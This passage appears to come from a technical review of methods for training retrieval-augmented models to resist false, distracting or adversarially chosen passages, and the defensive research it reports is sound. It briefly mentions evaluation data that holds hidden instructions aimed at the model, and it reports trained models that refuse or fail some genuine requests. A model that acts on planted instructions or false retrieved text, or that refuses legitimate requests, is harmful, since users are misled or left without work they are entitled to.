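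Explanations can teach the reader what to look for if they are based on something in the input. This is hard to guarantee when the model writing them has already seen the correct answer, as GPT-3.5 had in Pan and colleagues' work. For the Pink Floyd item, such a model would have to invent a reason to prefer passage 1.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) dealt with this problem in *EchoSpec* when they made demonstrations for a search agent. They gave a model a hidden note naming the articles that led to the answer, let it search, and removed the note afterwards. They then discarded any demonstration in which the model searched for an article that neither the question nor an earlier passage had mentioned. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the demonstrations, this rule removed 7,897 of 39,568 attempts. Another 1,213 failed because the model mentioned the note.

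Abstention is the right target when the evidence is missing, but the trainer has to make sure it is. Deleting one passage is rarely enough, since other pages may state the same fact. Yang and colleagues searched the collection using the question, the answer and the deleted passage as queries, and hid any related passage that contained the answer. They repeated this up to four times and dropped the question if the answer still turned up. Even then, the reader may have memorized the answer, in which case the abstention target trains it to withhold an answer it could have given.

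What a model learns from a false passage depends on the target answer it is trained to give. *Faithfulness-QA* consists of counterfactual passages much like those in *RbFT*, but the target is the false answer stated in the passage. For a passage in which the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori at Lourdes in 1858, the target is "Kiyomori", although the original passage names Bernadette Soubirous. Ju and colleagues designed the set for the opposite problem, in which a model ignores an accurate, up-to-date document because it remembers something else. They had not yet trained a model on it. Each item also includes the original answer, so a trainer could use the set to teach a model to doubt false passages by making that answer the target.

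If passage 4 is the only passage the reader receives, the target would be *The Dark Side of the Moon* in *RbFT* and *Wish You Were Here* in *Faithfulness-QA*. With a single passage, the reader can learn a blanket rule from either target, which would be to trust its memory in *RbFT* and to trust the text in *Faithfulness-QA*.

*EchoSpec* makes the target answer depend on which text was changed. Its agents search a copy of Wikipedia in which one primary passage contains the answer. If the researchers add pages that merely assert a false answer, the target remains the true answer. If they edit the primary passage, the target changes to match the edit. An agent that always follows its memory fails the items with an edited primary passage, and an agent that believes whatever it reads first fails many of the items with added pages.

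### Choosing the proportion of false material

The model learns how often to expect a falsehood based on the share of training items that contain one. In some items, more than half the passages must be false so that the model doesn't learn to simply accept whatever most passages say.

| Work | Mixture |
|---|---|
| *Finetune-RAG* | One true and one false passage in each of 1,653 items |
| *RbFT* | Each of five passages replaced with a probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 |
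| *Beyond Belief* | 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones |
| *EchoSpec*, reinforcement learning | Half of all attempts on the unaltered collection, half on altered ones. Of the altered ones, 40% have added false claims, 25% deleted evidence, 15% added true claims, 10% extra copies of the evidence and 10% edited evidence |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that pairing one true passage with one false passage is a simplification, since real searches return several passages of varying quality. A model trained on such pairs could learn that exactly one passage is always false, and then reject a good passage whenever both are good.

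The settings in *RbFT* leave some training items with none of their original passages. If each of the five passages is replaced independently with probability $\tau$, this happens with probability $\tau^5$, which is 1% at $\tau = 0.4$, 33% at 0.8 and 100% at 1.0. If the five settings of $\tau$ are equally common, about 28% of the items have no original passage left. The target is still the correct answer, so those items mainly train the reader to rely on memory, or to guess if it has no memory of the answer.

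Kanaan and colleagues directly compare training on a mixed set with training on one that has no falsehoods. Their models acted on notices, for example by making a payment or changing a calendar entry, rather than answering questions. The researchers trained one version on genuine notices only. They trained another on equal numbers of genuine and false notices, with the correct action as the target for genuine notices and a refusal as the target for false ones. They then tested both versions on 203 genuine requests and on 204 real scam messages and false claims, after asking the model to rate each message's credibility.

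| Model | Training data | Acted on false messages (%) | Completed genuine requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine only | 97.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half false | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Genuine only | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Half false | 15.5 | 83.9 |

Training on genuine notices alone made both models more likely to act on false messages. Training on the balanced set reversed this, but Gemma then failed to complete 16% of the genuine requests, so an even split can still lead to overcorrection. Much of the protection depended on the request for a rating. Without it, Llama acted on 70.9% of the false messages after balanced training, and Gemma on 43.8%.

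Filtering demonstrations can change the mix of cases a model is trained on. For the demonstrations in *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues planned for 60% of the altered cases to contain false claims and 15% to contain extra copies of the true evidence. After they removed failed demonstrations, the shares were 51% and 24%. Any filter that keeps only successes will tend to remove the hardest cases in this way.

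### When the reader learns the writer's style

In *RbFT*, people wrote the original passages, and Llama wrote every passage whose target label is "incorrect". In *Finetune-RAG*, the true extracts come from real documents, and GPT-4o wrote all the false ones. A reader model trained on either set could therefore do well by recognising the style of the language model that wrote the false passages, without ever comparing two claims. Such a reader would accept a false passage written by a person and reject an accurate one drafted with that language model.

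The differences can be crude. GPT-4's false passages in Hong and colleagues' data average 123 in length, compared with 106 for entity-swapped passages, because GPT-4 sometimes added sentences to justify the new answer. One false document in Gokul and colleagues' data opens by denying that Apple Remote Desktop is a Macintosh application or that it replaced an earlier product, and few real pages begin by denying something nobody has claimed. Entity swaps can be recognized by mismatched phrases like "Amritsar, Illinois".

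An ordinary test will not show that a reader model has learned the writer's style if the test passages come from the same writer. Lee and colleagues tested on a tenth of their own data set, so a model that had learned GPT-4o's style would have scored well there too. They list such artefacts among the study's limitations.

One precaution is to use different language models to write the training and test material. This helps to show whether the model being trained has learned the style of the training material, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning it. Hong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for their training passages and GPT-4 for their test passages, though two models from one company may write in similar styles. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) puts the misleading material in the questions instead of the passages, and uses Qwen-3-32B to write the training versions and GPT-4o to write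 the test versions.

Hong and colleagues also compared methods of alteration by training their classifier on entity swaps, on rewritten passages, and on both together. They concluded that it needs both kinds in training to handle both at once.

Yang and colleagues address the cause by giving true and false claims the same wording. For each question, a language model writes several short passages that state an answer without supporting it. The researchers then make two versions of each passage, one with the true answer and one with a false answer of the same type, and change nothing else in the title or body. For the Pink Floyd question, this would produce two fan pages that differ only in whether they name *The Dark Side of the Moon* or *Wish You Were Here*. Because the true and false versions match in style, length and number of copies, a model can't use those features to tell which claim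 is true.

To check the result, they trained a simple classifier to separate the true claims from the false ones by word frequency. The classifier uses a measure called TF-IDF, which gives a word $w$ in a passage $d$ the weight

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the passage, $N$ is the number of passages, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number that contain the word. Common words such as "the" get a weight near zero, and rare words get a high one. The classifier uses only these weights, not the meaning of the claims, so if it could separate true passages from false ones well, the wording alone would reveal which were false.

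Yang and colleagues report the classifier's performance as an AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen false passage a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

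Suppose three false passages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false passage scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a false and a true passage, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On the two test sets in *EchoSpec*, the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.68, low but clearly above chance. Only the answers differ between the two versions, so they are presumably the source of the remaining signal. For instance, a model asked for a plausible wrong answer may choose famous names too often. A low score on this check also doesn't prove that a language model would find nothing, because word counts don't capture how well an answer fits its sentence, which a reader can notice.

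The trained agents remained sensitive to style despite the identical wording. When the collection held eight false copies written by Qwen3-32B, which had also written the training passages, the 7-billion-parameter agent switched to the false answer on 19.0% of the questions it had previously got right. When the copies came from Phi-4, which had written none of the training passages, it switched on 38.8%. The two test sets contain different questions, but that explains little of the gap, since the untrained model switched on 57.1% and 60.5% respectively.

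Most of the difference came from cases where the agent had failed to find the primary passage and had to decide whether to abstain. The agent could have learned that short passages in Qwen's style are not evidence, which would help it less with Phi-4's passages. It could not have learned that Qwen's style means "false", because some of Qwen's passages were true, in a proportion set by the design.

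### Errors in the trusted evidence

The true passages need checking as well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues built SelectBench, a data set in which every item combines evidence that supports the answer with bad text. The bad text includes wrong summaries, facts about a similarly named entity, outdated information, advice to trust the wrong source, and hidden instructions to the model.

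Each of the 1,300 training items had at least one review, and 1,105 had two. Another 646 candidates were rejected: 377 because their evidence overlapped with the test set, 156 after a review of the evidence and labels, 58 because the question was a duplicate, and 55 for other faults.

The serious fault was in the test set, and Chen and colleagues found it only after training. When the program that assembled the trusted evidence failed to find a supporting sentence, it could insert one that did not support the answer. The corrected version has different trusted evidence in 233 of the 325 test items. In a faulty item, a model could give the expected answer only from memory or by guessing, so the test partly measured what the model already knew instead of how well it selected evidence. Chen and colleagues discarded the old scores and retested all their models. On the corrected set, the trained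 models scored three to four percentage points higher than the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

Automatic checks can miss faults like this because they usually compare text strings, not meanings. Ju and colleagues report that 200 randomly chosen items passed all four of their checks, which included whether the new name was present and the old one absent. All 200 came from the half of their data based on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A printed example from the other half asks which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency. The target answer is Sri Lanka, but the passage still names the Maldives. This may be only an error in the printed table, but if the item itself has the same fault, a model that follows the passage would be marked wrong.

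A more reliable check is to ask a strong model each question twice, once without any sources and once with only the trusted evidence. If the model gives the target answer only when it has the evidence, the evidence probably supports that answer.

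## Fine-tuning on a mixture of accurate and misleading passages

A trainer can use ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune a model on a set of questions, mixed passages and target outputs. The main design choice is whether the target contains only the answer or also a judgement of each passage.

### Training on the answer alone

Let $q$ be a question, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ a set of passages of which some are misleading, and $y$ the target text. In the notation of Tu and colleagues, slightly adapted, the objective is

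$$\max_{\Theta} \sum_{(q,\tilde{\mathcal{D}},y)} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log p_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi(\Theta)}\big(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, q,\, \tilde{\mathcal{D}}\big)$$

The original parameters $\Phi_0$ stay fixed, and training learns only the adjustment $\Delta\Phi(\Theta)$. Tu and colleagues use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the adjustment to each weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a width of 16, training learns 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA reduces the resources needed for training and helps preserve the model's general abilities.

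Training changes the parameters by following the gradient of the loss. Let $z_v$ be the score the model gives to a candidate token $v$ before it turns scores into probabilities. For one token of the target,

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p(y_i))}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_i]$$

where the last term is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other. Suppose the reader, given the five Nobel passages, assigns a probability of 0.2 to "Wilhelm" and 0.7 to "Albert". Training pushes the score of "Wilhelm" up with a strength of 0.8 and that of "Albert" down with a strength of 0.7. The push reaches every part of the network that influenced those scores. One part may have recalled the physics prize, another may have matched the forum post to the blog, and a third may simply favour whichever passage comes first. The formula has no term for the reason behind an answer, so all three get credit if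 they favoured "Wilhelm".

If the reader model already gives "Wilhelm" a probability of 0.98, the push toward that answer is only 0.02, and the question contributes almost nothing to training, even if the model reached that probability by ignoring the passages. If two cues point to the same answer throughout the training set, the model can't learn from the loss which one to rely on, so the trainer has to include items on which they disagree. If the answer is in neither the passages nor the model's memory, the model can lower the loss only by memorising that item or guessing better.

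Finetune-RAG applies this objective in its simplest form. Each prompt contains one true and one fictitious passage, and the target is an answer written from the true one. Lee and colleagues want the reader to answer as if the fictitious passage were absent. Because the prompt doesn't label the passages, the reader can do this only to the extent that it can identify the fictitious one from the text or its own memory.

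GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 77.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers accurate before training and 98.2% after it, a drop from 38 errors to 3 on a test set of about 165 questions. A second version, with tags around each passage, improved from 78.8% to 97.0%, and had already reached 95.8% after six updates of 64 examples each. Such fast learning suggests that the model learned to use a cue it could already detect. Writing style is an obvious candidate, because GPT-4o wrote every fictitious passage and the prompt instructed the model not to add its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues did not test the trained model on prompts with only true passages, so it is unclear whether it had started to reject one passage in every pair.

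### Choosing passages that mislead the reader

The gradient formula also implies that easy items are mostly wasted, because a passage that never misleads the reader produces almost no push. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, therefore measure how much each passage misleads a model before deciding whether to train on it. They show the model the question $q$ with one passage $p$ that lacks the answer, and tell it to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain one. The distracting effect is the probability that it fails to do so:

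$$DE_q(p) = 1 - p_{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q,\, p)$$

The measurement takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write an answer. It also predicts harm in a more realistic setting. Llama-3.1-8B got 80.6% of the questions right when given only a passage that contained the answer. Adding a passage with an effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy to 80.1%, and adding one with an effect above 0.8 lowered it to 73.9%. Llama-3.3-70B fell by a similar amount, from 81.1% to 75.2%. The seven models tested were mostly distracted by the same passages, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76.

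Search engines are good at finding such passages. Among unhelpful results, those ranked highest were the most distracting, and adding a second ranking program to improve the search made the top ones even more distracting. For about half of the questions, though, the most distracting passage came from another source, such as a language model told to mention a wrong answer in a hedged or negated form. One of these passages described it as a popular misconception that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as the answer, even though the passage correctly called this a misconception and another passage named the right film, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

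Amiraz and colleagues then built three training sets from the same 800 questions, pairing each question with five passages and using the correct answer as the target. The first set used ordinary search results and the second used reranked ones. In the third, half the questions had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting passages. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, split by whether any of the five test passages contained the answer.

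| Training passages | Natural Questions, answer present | Natural Questions, answer absent | TriviaQA, answer present | TriviaQA, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 | 12.8 | 86.4 | 39.8 |
| Search results | 62.4 | 21.0 | 87.1 | 56.8 |
| Reranked results | 63.2 | 19.9 | 87.5 | 58.4 |
| Most distracting | 59.8 | 32.0 | 87.0 | 68.9 |

When no passage contains the answer, a correct reply has to come from memory or luck. Training on the distracting set has an advantage only in those columns. On Natural Questions, the only one of the two question sets used in training, the model scored 3.4 points lower than with reranked results when the answer was present. It still did better there than before fine-tuning, so it was still using the passages, but it mainly learned to rely on its memory. The design encourages this, because in half the items the passages did not contain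 the answer.

The smaller Llama-3.2-3B gained more broadly. On TriviaQA, training on the most distracting passages raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% when the answer was present and from 38.0% to 54.1% when it was absent. Neither of the two ordinary training sets raised accuracy by more than 0.2 points in either case.

### Training on a judgement of each passage

Hong and colleagues attached their passage classifier to Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an older design in which an encoder processes each passage separately, together with the question, and a decoder writes an answer from all the results. The classifier, a single layer, takes the encoding of each passage and estimates whether someone has altered it. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

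$$L = L_{\text{qa}} + L_{\text{bce}} + L_{\text{contra}}$$

$L_{\text{qa}}$ is the usual loss on the answer. With $t_m = 1$ for an altered passage, $t_m = 0$ for an original and $p_m$ as the classifier's estimated probability of alteration, the second term is

$$L_{\text{bce}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[t_m \log p_m + (1-t_m)\log(1-p_m)\big]$$

Altered passages are a minority, so a classifier could keep this loss fairly low by labeling every passage as original. The third term counters that by contrasting the altered and original passages for the same question. Averaged over three levels of alteration, exact-match accuracy on a sample of 256 questions was 38.2% without the classifier, 43.0% with the second term alone, 42.6% with the third alone and 44.3% with both.

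When entity swaps had altered a quarter of the passages, 96% of those the classifier flagged were altered, but it missed 35% of the altered ones. GPT-3.5, which received only an instruction to find altered passages, did little better than random flagging. When GPT-4 had rewritten 15%, 25% and 35% of the passages, 18%, 26% and 38% of GPT-3.5's flags were correct, respectively.

Because FiD encodes each passage separately, the classifier can't compare one passage with another. It has to rely on mismatches within the text, style, or knowledge stored in the encoder. FiD answered only 14.7% of the test questions correctly without passages, so recall of the answers can't explain much of its detection. It may still recognise some statements as false without being able to answer the question.

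Hong and colleagues also included the classifier's predictions in GPT-3.5's prompt. With 35% of passages altered, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 24.2% to 28.6%, still below the 36.8% it scored with no passages. The altered passages that the classifier missed were enough to make retrieval lower accuracy.

In Tu and colleagues' RbFT, the model that answers the question also labels every passage. It sees the whole list as it does this, so it can in principle use disagreements between passages. To find out what the labels contribute, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B with two reduced versions of the method. In the first, the model was trained to label damaged sets of passages but to answer only from the original search results. In the second, it was trained to answer from damaged sets but not to label passages. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over three question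 sets.

| Training | Original passages | 40% false on average | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
| Labels, with answers from original passages | 49.7 | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| Answers from damaged passages only | 42.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| Labels and answers from damaged passages | 48.4 | 44.2 | 33.8 |

Training on answers alone slightly reduced accuracy on the original passages, but adding the labels more than made up for this. The labelling version also achieved most of the improvement at 40%, although it had never been trained to answer questions with false passages present. It is uncertain how much of that came from the labels, because Tu and colleagues did not train a version on original passages without labels. Ordinary training in answering questions from search results would probably have raised the scores somewhat.

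The last column reflects the model's ability to answer without a correct passage. If the rewriting worked, none of the five passages still stated the correct answer, so the model could not find it by choosing between them. The untrained model scored 26.5% with no passages. The fully trained one scored 33.8% with five false ones, so it had evidently learned to fall back on memory. Tu and colleagues suggest that a false passage on the right subject may help the model recall the correct answer. The fine-tuned model may also be better at answering from memory, which they did not measure, and the 3-billion-parameter model that rewrote the passages may have left traces of the correct answers in some of them.

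### Writing out the reasoning before the answer

Labels for individual passages still don't show how the passages relate to one another. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) train readers to write structured notes, called a reasoning trace, before answering. The reader marks each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one or irrelevant, and notes its key fact and a rough quality label that annotators based on its web address. It then assigns the whole set to one of five types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. Finally, it answers with citations, or declines if the evidence is insufficient.

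None of the labels for a single document means "false". For the Nobel question, the blog post would probably be labeled as partial support, because the test set's annotation rules give that label to contradictory evidence. Only the type assigned to the whole set of documents, "misinformation", would indicate the falsehood, and it requires the reader to correct the Einstein claim in its answer.

A panel of language models annotated the data, and people reviewed the conflict types and a sample of the document labels. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 questions and tested them on 736 others, 128 of which had insufficient evidence. They also trained a version of two of the models on the final answers alone. The table compares the versions when the prompt had only 40 words of instruction. The correct-answer rate covers the 487 questions with a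 single right answer.

| Model | Training | Correct refusals (of 128) | Needless refusals (of 608) | Correct-answer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 1 | 2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | 119 | 52 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Traces | 127 | 17 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 2 | 1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers only | 107 | 53 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Traces | 115 | 18 | 68.6 |

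Both kinds of fine-tuning taught the models to abstain, and the traces made them much more selective about when to do so, but no better at finding the correct answer. Qwen answered correctly less often after training, and its 18 needless refusals explain only part of the drop. Across all four models and three prompt lengths, the correct-answer rate rose in seven of twelve comparisons, about what chance would produce.

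The comparison with answer-only training also doesn't isolate the effect of the traces. The trace-trained models saw 3 to 6% more source questions and did separate exercises in labelling documents and naming the type of conflict. Some of their advantage may come from those exercises rather than from writing a trace before each answer. Mishra and colleagues plan a version of the training that uses the same labels without the trace. Writing traces also makes each output about ten times as long as an answer-only model's.

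The main limitation for the problem of false sources is the small amount of relevant data. Only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples and 37 of the 736 test questions belong to the misinformation type. The results are therefore good evidence that a reader can learn to decline when its documents don't contain the answer, but little evidence about whether it can learn to reject a document that confidently states a wrong one. Mishra and colleagues also mention a related method by Wu and colleagues (2026), who derive a signal of conflict from the model's output probabilities and use it to select training data and build pairs of better and worse answers.

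### Comparing the gains

The headline improvements of these methods are hard to compare because their tests differ in difficulty and their starting points differ in strength. A fairer measure is the drop in accuracy from the original passages to a set in which some are misleading, compared for the same base model before and after training. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

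| Work and reader | Misleading condition | Original passages | Misleading passages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, FiD | 35% entity swaps | 63.3 → 63.2 | 30.6 → 36.4 | 32.7 → 26.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, FiD | 35% rewritten by GPT-4 | 62.5 → 62.5 | 28.5 → 30.1 | 34.0 → 32.4 |
| Tu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 40% false | 43.8 → 48.4 | 32.8 → 44.2 | 11.0 → 4.2 |
| Tu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | All false | 43.8 → 48.4 | 9.0 → 33.8 | 34.8 → 14.6 |
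| Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 40% false | 41.8 → 45.4 | 30.4 → 40.4 | 11.4 → 5.0 |
| Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | All false | 41.8 → 45.4 | 8.9 → 25.1 | 32.9 → 20.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | One true, one false | Not tested | 77.0 → 98.2 | Unknown |

Amiraz and colleagues compared the same questions with and without a distracting passage, but only for models they had not fine-tuned. Mishra and colleagues made no such comparison, so neither study's results fit this format.

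RbFT has the largest measured reduction, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost when 40% of passages are false, and it also raises accuracy on the original passages. However, it starts from an off-the-shelf chat model, so some of the improvement may come from practice on these question sets. Hong and colleagues' results come closer to isolating the effect of learning to detect alterations, because FiD had already learned to answer questions from passages. That effect is modest for entity swaps. Against GPT-4's rewrites, the gain is about four more correct answers out of 256 on Natural Questions but 12.2 points on TriviaQA, so the benefit depends heavily on the questions.

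Fine-tuning did not seriously reduce performance on the original passages in any of these tests. However, those passages are mostly accurate and cover well-known subjects, so a model that had learned to rely on its memorized knowledge would also do well on them.

### Whether stronger models still need elaborate training

Careful selection of training passages may be wasted effort if newer models resist bad passages without help. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Robust RAG* by applying the same training methods to an older and a newer model. The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over four question sets, with ordinary search results as the test passages.

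| Passages used in training | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, a few examples in the prompt | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| A passage with the answer, dropping questions that lack one | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| A passage with the answer, or else the top result | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| The top result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| A random choice from the question's results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| A result for a different question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
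| A mixture of high-ranked, low-ranked and random passages | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Several retrieval conditions, with a penalty for uneven performance | 46.7 | 46.9 |

The older model scored clearly higher with the penalty in the last row, known as IRM, than with any simpler method. The newer model reached almost the same score with IRM, but did better when trained simply on the top result. The gap between the best and worst training methods was 11.1 points for the older model and 7.8 for the newer one. RAAT, which trains against the most damaging version of the retrieved text, also did worse than the simple methods on the newer model. In a further comparison of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, those with up to 3 billion learned more from passages that contained the answer, while larger ones learned more from random results.

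Ding and colleagues propose that stronger models already have the abilities that special training was meant to teach. On one question set, Llama-2 was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones (95.8 against 93.8 out of 100), whereas Llama-3 was more confident in its right answers (97.5 against 91.3).

Their findings are evidence against complicated fine-tuning recipes, but not against fine-tuning itself. Training Llama-3 on randomly chosen results still raised its exact-match score by 13.5 points. A little of this gain may come from matching the expected wording more closely, since mismatched wording probably explains much of why Llama-2 started at only 2.2%. But F1, which gives credit for partial overlap in wording, also rose by 13 points.

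Ding and colleagues also planted no falsehoods in their test passages, which came from a Wikipedia search. Such passages include many distractors but few written to state a wrong answer. A model can learn to ignore off-topic text while still relying on false statements in relevant passages. In the *RAGSTRESS* tests, Qwen3-32B, which is larger and newer than Llama-3-8B, still got most questions wrong when the passages contained a substituted answer.

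### The attention argument against standard fine-tuning

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, take nearly the opposite view, that standard fine-tuning is too weak for the job. Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism that decides how much a token draws on each of the others. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors for two tokens and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, the attention score is $x_i^T W x_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment $\Delta W$, so each score changes by

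$$\delta_{ij} = x_i^T\, \Delta W\, x_j$$

Ideally this change would cut the shares of irrelevant tokens to zero and leave the balance among relevant ones as it was. Softmax makes each share proportional to the exponential of its score, so the ratio between the shares of two relevant tokens $j$ and $k$ changes by a factor of $e^{\delta_{ij}-\delta_{ik}}$. If fine-tuning raises one score by 0.5 more than the other, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.65. Liu and colleagues prove that to keep every share within a fraction $\epsilon$ of its ideal value, the spread of the changes over relevant tokens has to satisfy

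$$\max_j \delta_{ij} - \min_k \delta_{ik} \;\lesssim\; \ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

A tolerance of 10% allows a spread of about 0.105. The adjustment must therefore push irrelevant tokens far down while treating all relevant ones almost identically, which is hard to do with a single matrix.

The theorem states a condition that a successful adjustment must meet, but it doesn't show that training can't meet it or that the original balance of attention is best for the task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with many attention heads could use some to filter and others to reason. They reply that fine-tuning can't change an existing model enough to do this without making it forget other things, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish.

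Their remedy passes each change through a function $g$ before adding it to the score:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases}\max(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & x \ge 0\\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & x < 0\end{cases}$$

With $\xi = 5$, changes of 2 and 3 for two relevant tokens become 4.82 and 4.98, and a change of −2 for an irrelevant token becomes −4.82. This widens the gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens and almost removes the difference between the two relevant ones.

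Each prompt in the experiments combined the passages known to contain the answer with three other retrieved passages. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.2% over five question sets without training, 72.0% after standard LoRA training and 74.2% with the new function. Standard fine-tuning achieved about nine-tenths of the total gain, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is often ineffective. The best support for that claim comes from ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. With the question placed first, standard training raised the ASQA score only from 42.0% to 42.3%, while the new function raised it to 47.2%. Liu and colleagues did not report results with the three extra passages removed, so the tests don't show whether the models got better at filtering or at reading in general.

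Moving the question ahead of the passages also improved results without fine-tuning. It raised Llama-3.1-8B from 46.7% to 52.4% on Natural Questions, and GPT-4o from 56.3% to 61.2%. These models process text in order, so the tokens of a passage can't draw on a question that comes after them.

These experiments, like those by Ding and colleagues, involve unhelpful passages rather than deliberately false ones. The theory also doesn't carry over easily to false passages. Zero attention is a sensible ideal for an irrelevant passage because the reader loses nothing by ignoring it. But a false passage is relevant, and the reader usually has to compare it with the others to discover that it is false. Tu and colleagues examined one example in which their trained model resisted a false passage naming Toronto. The model's attention to "Toronto" had decreased, but it had spread over more of the surrounding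 text instead of leaving the passage altogether.

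## Training against an attacker model that changes during training

False passages written before training begins become less useful as the reader learns. Once the reader answers "Wilhelm" with near certainty despite the Einstein blog post, further training on that post hardly changes the reader. But it may have learned to do this by memorizing the post's wording, in which case a differently worded post could still mislead it, and nothing left in the training set would correct the weakness.

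Reinforcement learning has the same limit, since under GRPO a question the reader always gets right contributes nothing to training. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), which trains a detector of AI-written text, moves to harder documents as the model improves, but a fixed collection eventually runs out of them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited data set and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Adversarial training instead keeps searching for whatever currently misleads the reader.

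### The min-max objective

Let $x$ be a question with its retrieved passages, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the reader's parameters and $L$ the loss. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of changes the attacker can make to the passages. Adversarial training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} L\big(\theta,\, z(x),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds the change that gives the reader the highest loss on each question. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower that loss, averaged over questions.

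Suppose the reader's loss on the Nobel question is 0.1 with accurate passages alone, 0.2 with a random passage added, 0.6 with the chemistry page added and 1.4 with the Einstein blog post added. Ordinary fine-tuning on all four versions lowers their average loss, which starts at 0.575. Adversarial training uses whichever version has the highest loss, so it trains on the blog post version until that loss drops below 0.6, and then switches to the chemistry page version.

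### RAAT: picking the worst of four versions

RAAT (retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training) was an early use of this objective for retrieved text. Fang, Bai and colleagues introduced it in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024). RAAT's attacker only chooses among prepared texts.

1. Each question has four versions. One contains only an accurate passage, and the others add a random passage, a distractor or a counterfactual passage made by entity swapping.
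2. A program computes the reader's loss on the correct answer for all four versions.
3. The program takes the highest loss and adds a penalty for uneven performance, $L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$. For the Nobel losses above, this gives about 1.57.
4. An added layer learns to name the kind of noise in each version. Its loss joins the total, $L_{\text{RAAT}} = 2L_{\text{ada}} + L_{\text{cls}}$, and the program updates the reader.

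Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, using each question twice. Of the 9,000 updates, 3,165 used the counterfactual version and 2,706 used the distractor. They tested the model on 3,000 other questions from the same three datasets. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Accurate passage only | Random passage added | Distractor added | Counterfactual added |
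|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Accurate passage only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Top two search results | 73.4 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 65.7 |
| All four versions of every question | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

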